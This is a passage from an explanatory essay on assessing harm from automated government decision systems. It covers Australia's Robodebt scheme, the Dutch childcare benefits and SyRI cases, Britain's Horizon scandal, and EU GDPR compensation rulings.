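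Robodebt's errors and its burden of proof reinforced each other. A compliance officer who phoned the woman in the example would probably have learned within minutes that she had lost her job mid-year.

### What officials knew

The strongest evidence about the government's conduct came from its own files. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Commonwealth produced over 958,000 documents, and the commission held 303 hours of hearings.

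The documents record repeated warnings. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might be unlawful. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet the following month said no legislation was needed and didn't mention averaging. Tribunal members later set aside individual debts because an average couldn't prove that a person owed money. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave draft advice that the practice was unlawful, but officials neither had the advice finalised nor acted on it.

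The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and reported that it calculated accurate debts from the available information. Ministers cited his report against their critics. But officials had given him a false account of why the department dropped its earlier legal objection. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that one of these officials, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled him.

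In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia approved a $112 million settlement for people affected by Robodebt. The government had already promised to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had actually known it was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

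After the Royal Commission published its evidence, two recipients sought to reopen the settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to pay up to another $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved the new settlement in June 2026. He thought the case for misfeasance was particularly strong from 2017 onwards, but the new settlement meant no court had to decide it.

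The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and only one mentions bias. That one is for a body to audit automated decisions for fairness and usability. The commission also recommended that the government give people a clear way to challenge automated decisions, publish the rules behind them, and treat debtors with dignity.

### Establishing causes without a comparison group

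Unlike an experiment, an inquiry usually has no comparison group. It can instead use process tracing, which means working out what each competing explanation predicts at every step and checking those predictions against the evidence.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera uses the term "hoop test" for a check that an explanation must pass to remain plausible. Some officials might have believed in March 2015 that the proposal no longer involved averaging, which would explain why they told Cabinet that it needed no new law. If so, the planned number of reviews or the expected savings should have changed substantially. But the number was still 866,857, and the savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. The Royal Commission concluded that nobody closely involved could have believed the proposal had fundamentally changed.

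That is a strong inference about what insiders in general must have known, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and four had not. It also concluded that the admissible evidence against the two was not enough to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt.

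Agreement among witnesses also strengthens the evidence, provided that they aren't repeating one another. Suppose a person is three times as likely to report an unexplained debt if the system produces false debts as if it works properly. One account then multiplies the odds that the system is faulty by 3, and five independent accounts multiply them by 3^5, or 243. If four of the five people are repeating the first, all five accounts together multiply the odds by only 3. In the Robodebt case, recipients, tribunal members and welfare organisations identified the same fault from different sources of information.

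Investigators should also look for cases that don't fit their account of the harm. Rosemary Gay, aged 76, told the Royal Commission about a $65,000 debt that a senior official admitted she couldn't possibly owe. According to The New Daily (2023), the system had in effect doubled her reported income. Averaging alone wouldn't do that, but the commission found another fault that could. When the system failed to match an employer's name in two sets of records, it sometimes counted the same earnings twice. Other recipients really had been overpaid. Their cases refute the claim that every Robodebt was false, though they don't make averaging lawful.

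Interviews can reveal how a system causes harm when official records don't show it. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the American political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes how Indiana automated its welfare applications from 2006. Caseworkers had each been responsible for particular families, but the state replaced them with call centres, where whoever was free took the next task. If a document went missing or an applicant missed a call, the system could record a "failure to cooperate". Omega Young missed an appointment because she was in hospital with cancer, and the state cut off her medical cover.

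Applicants and caseworkers both told Eubanks that because nobody was responsible for the whole case, nobody had to find out who had made a mistake, and the applicant bore the consequences. A table of reasons for refusal would have listed Young as uncooperative. Eubanks also reports that the state refused more than a million applications in three years, 54% more than in the previous three, though some of the increase could be due to a rise in applications.

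### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents on childcare benefits as fraudsters. A comparison between groups did reveal part of the harm, but Narayanan uses the case as an example of harm caused mainly by a lack of procedural protections, such as explanations and appeals.

The tax authority chose which applications to check using a risk-scoring model that took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights reported in 2022 that the tax authority had selected parents of foreign origin for checks more often than other parents. The wrong here was treating one group worse than another, and selection rates are a suitable way to measure that.

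The authority's treatment of parents after selection was a separate wrong. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and the authority took an all-or-nothing approach to proof. A parent who received €10,000 in benefits but couldn't document the last €200 of her own contribution could have to repay all €10,000. If officials decided she had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused her a normal repayment plan. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

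An invented example shows that the two wrongs are separate. Suppose 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch parents have made the same small mistakes, and the authority uses a model that selects 20 of the Dutch parents and 60 of the others. All 80 have to repay everything they received. If the authority removes nationality from the model and it then selects 40 parents from each group, the disparity is gone, but 80 families still face ruin over small mistakes. If the authority keeps the biased model but asks parents to repay only the amounts they can't document, it prevents most of the financial damage but still discriminates.

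A parliamentary committee mainly investigated how parents had been treated. Its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the following month. A Dutch citizen who lost her home over a missing receipt had as much reason as anyone to complain about the all-or-nothing rule, even though the model had made her less likely to be selected.

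### SyRI and the right to private life

A Dutch court stopped another system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), without evidence of a disparity or a false accusation. SyRI combined records from the tax authority, benefits agencies, local councils and other bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law that authorised it.

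On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that this law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that preventing welfare fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law didn't provide enough safeguards to strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion on people's privacy. The government would not disclose the risk model or the indicators it used. It also had no general duty to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a risk report about them.

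The secrecy also made it impossible to measure whether SyRI discriminated. The government had used the system in poorer districts, and the court recognised a risk that it would reinforce prejudice. But the judges couldn't check whether officials had dealt with that risk. The secrecy counted against the system under Article 8, though it would have protected the system if the case had depended on proving a disparity.

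The ruling supports the argument about unaccountable power because the court objected to what officials could do without adequate checks. But it doesn't establish how many people SyRI harmed or that linking government records is always wrong. Courts can also find that a system's rules are good enough, as the High Court in London did when Thompson and Carlo challenged the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition policy.

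### Who comes forward

Testimony comes from people who are able and willing to give it. Victims of Robodebt had to register to receive money from the second settlement, and about 125,000 did (Garbutt-Young, *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*). The government had unlawfully claimed averaged debts from about 433,000 people. Even if all the registrants were in that group, about seven in ten of its members did not register.

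Those who stayed away may have suffered less or been harder to reach. Victoria Legal Aid's *Learning from robo-debt* quotes Isabella, who was homeless when the government pursued her: "You don't carry around all your paperwork when you are homeless." Someone in her position could easily miss a registration notice too. The people who died can't testify, though some of their mothers gave evidence to the Royal Commission.

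Testimony also depends on memory. A person who describes at a 2023 hearing how she reacted to a letter in 2016 has since read about a national scandal, which may change how she remembers her reaction. Officials have reasons to remember selectively. An email written at the time does not depend on later memory, although its author may have been careful about what to put in writing.

Testimony can't show how common an experience was, even if every witness is honest and remembers perfectly. The commission didn't select its 115 witnesses at random, so it couldn't estimate what share of the 433,000 became seriously anxious. Researchers could have estimated this by surveying a random sample of the 433,000, along with similar benefit recipients who had received no demand.

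Britain's Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry examined the harm caused by Horizon, accounting software that showed false shortfalls in local post offices. The Post Office made the people who ran those branches make up the shortfalls, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. In July 2025 the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, published a volume on the human impact. In it he describes individuals' bankruptcies, illnesses and treatment by their neighbours, and estimates that about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. He also finds a real possibility that 13 people killed themselves because of the false shortfalls, and reports that at least 59 others had considered suicide. These numbers are minimums, because the inquiry could count only the cases it learned about.

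Assessing Robodebt's income averaging required data on many recipients, because individual stories about false debts couldn't show whether averaging usually worked and had failed only a few people. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed departmental data on recipients' incomes for the Royal Commission and found that almost nobody on benefits had the steady income that averaging assumed, as ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* recounts. The department could have done this analysis before it sent any letters. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, Whiteford points out that students were especially likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

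Official records also helped people who never complained. The government had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people, and it used its records to identify whom to repay. The best-known totals, 433,000 people and $1.763 billion, describe debts that the government had no proper legal basis to claim. Nobody knows how many of those people owed nothing, because the government cancelled the debts without recalculating them all.

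### Compensation for harm without a price

Justice Beach called the suffering that Robodebt caused "immeasurable" and said that no amount of money could be adequate compensation. Under the settlement he approved, people from whom the government collected an averaged debt can generally take $1,750 without proving further harm. Those who never paid can receive $1,000 if they show that the demand caused them a loss. Anyone who wants more can submit evidence for individual assessment, which is capped at $50,000 for psychiatric illness and $20,000 for certain other non-financial harm. Services Australia expects to make the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

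These amounts don't measure suffering. The judge accepted the limits partly because the fund is finite, and the fixed payments save people from documenting small claims. One person objected that victims had often been too poor to see a doctor, and so had no medical records to prove what the debt had done to them. For larger claims, the settlement again requires people to produce old documents, though this time they can choose a smaller payment that doesn't require them.

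The Dutch government relied more heavily on a fixed amount, offering each recognised victim of the childcare benefits scandal at least €30,000. A flat sum is quick to pay and requires little proof, but it gives the same amount to a parent who endured a frightening year and one whose marriage ended. The government therefore also let parents claim more if their losses were greater.

Under Article 82 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can claim compensation for "non-material damage", meaning harm other than a loss of money or property. The claimant doesn't have to show that anyone else was treated better.

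In May 2023, the EU's Court of Justice set out the basic test for compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation. The Austrian postal service had used an algorithm to estimate people's political sympathies, and a man sought €1,000 because he was offended to be linked with a particular party. The court held that a claimant must have suffered damage caused by a breach of the regulation, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness.

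Later rulings clarified what counts as damage. In December 2023, in a case about data that hackers stole from Bulgaria's tax agency, the court held that fear of future misuse can count. The following month it ruled out compensation for a purely hypothetical risk, in a case where a shop gave a customer's documents to a stranger who returned them within half an hour, apparently without reading them. In October 2024 it accepted that an apology can be sufficient compensation if it fully makes up for the harm.

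The sums can be very small. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a German man €400 because a Commission website had caused his internet address to be sent to the United States without proper safeguards. That September, the Court of Justice considered the case of a job applicant whose prospective employer had sent a message about his salary negotiations to someone he knew. It held that feelings such as fear or annoyance can qualify as damage if the claimant proves that he had them and that the breach caused them. The seriousness of the employer's fault doesn't affect the amount, because the award is meant to compensate the applicant, not to punish the employer.

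European law can compensate a person for injury to her feelings even if a system treats every group alike, but it doesn't compensate every wrong to her dignity. If two applicants suffered the same breach, only the one who was upset by it could claim for distress.
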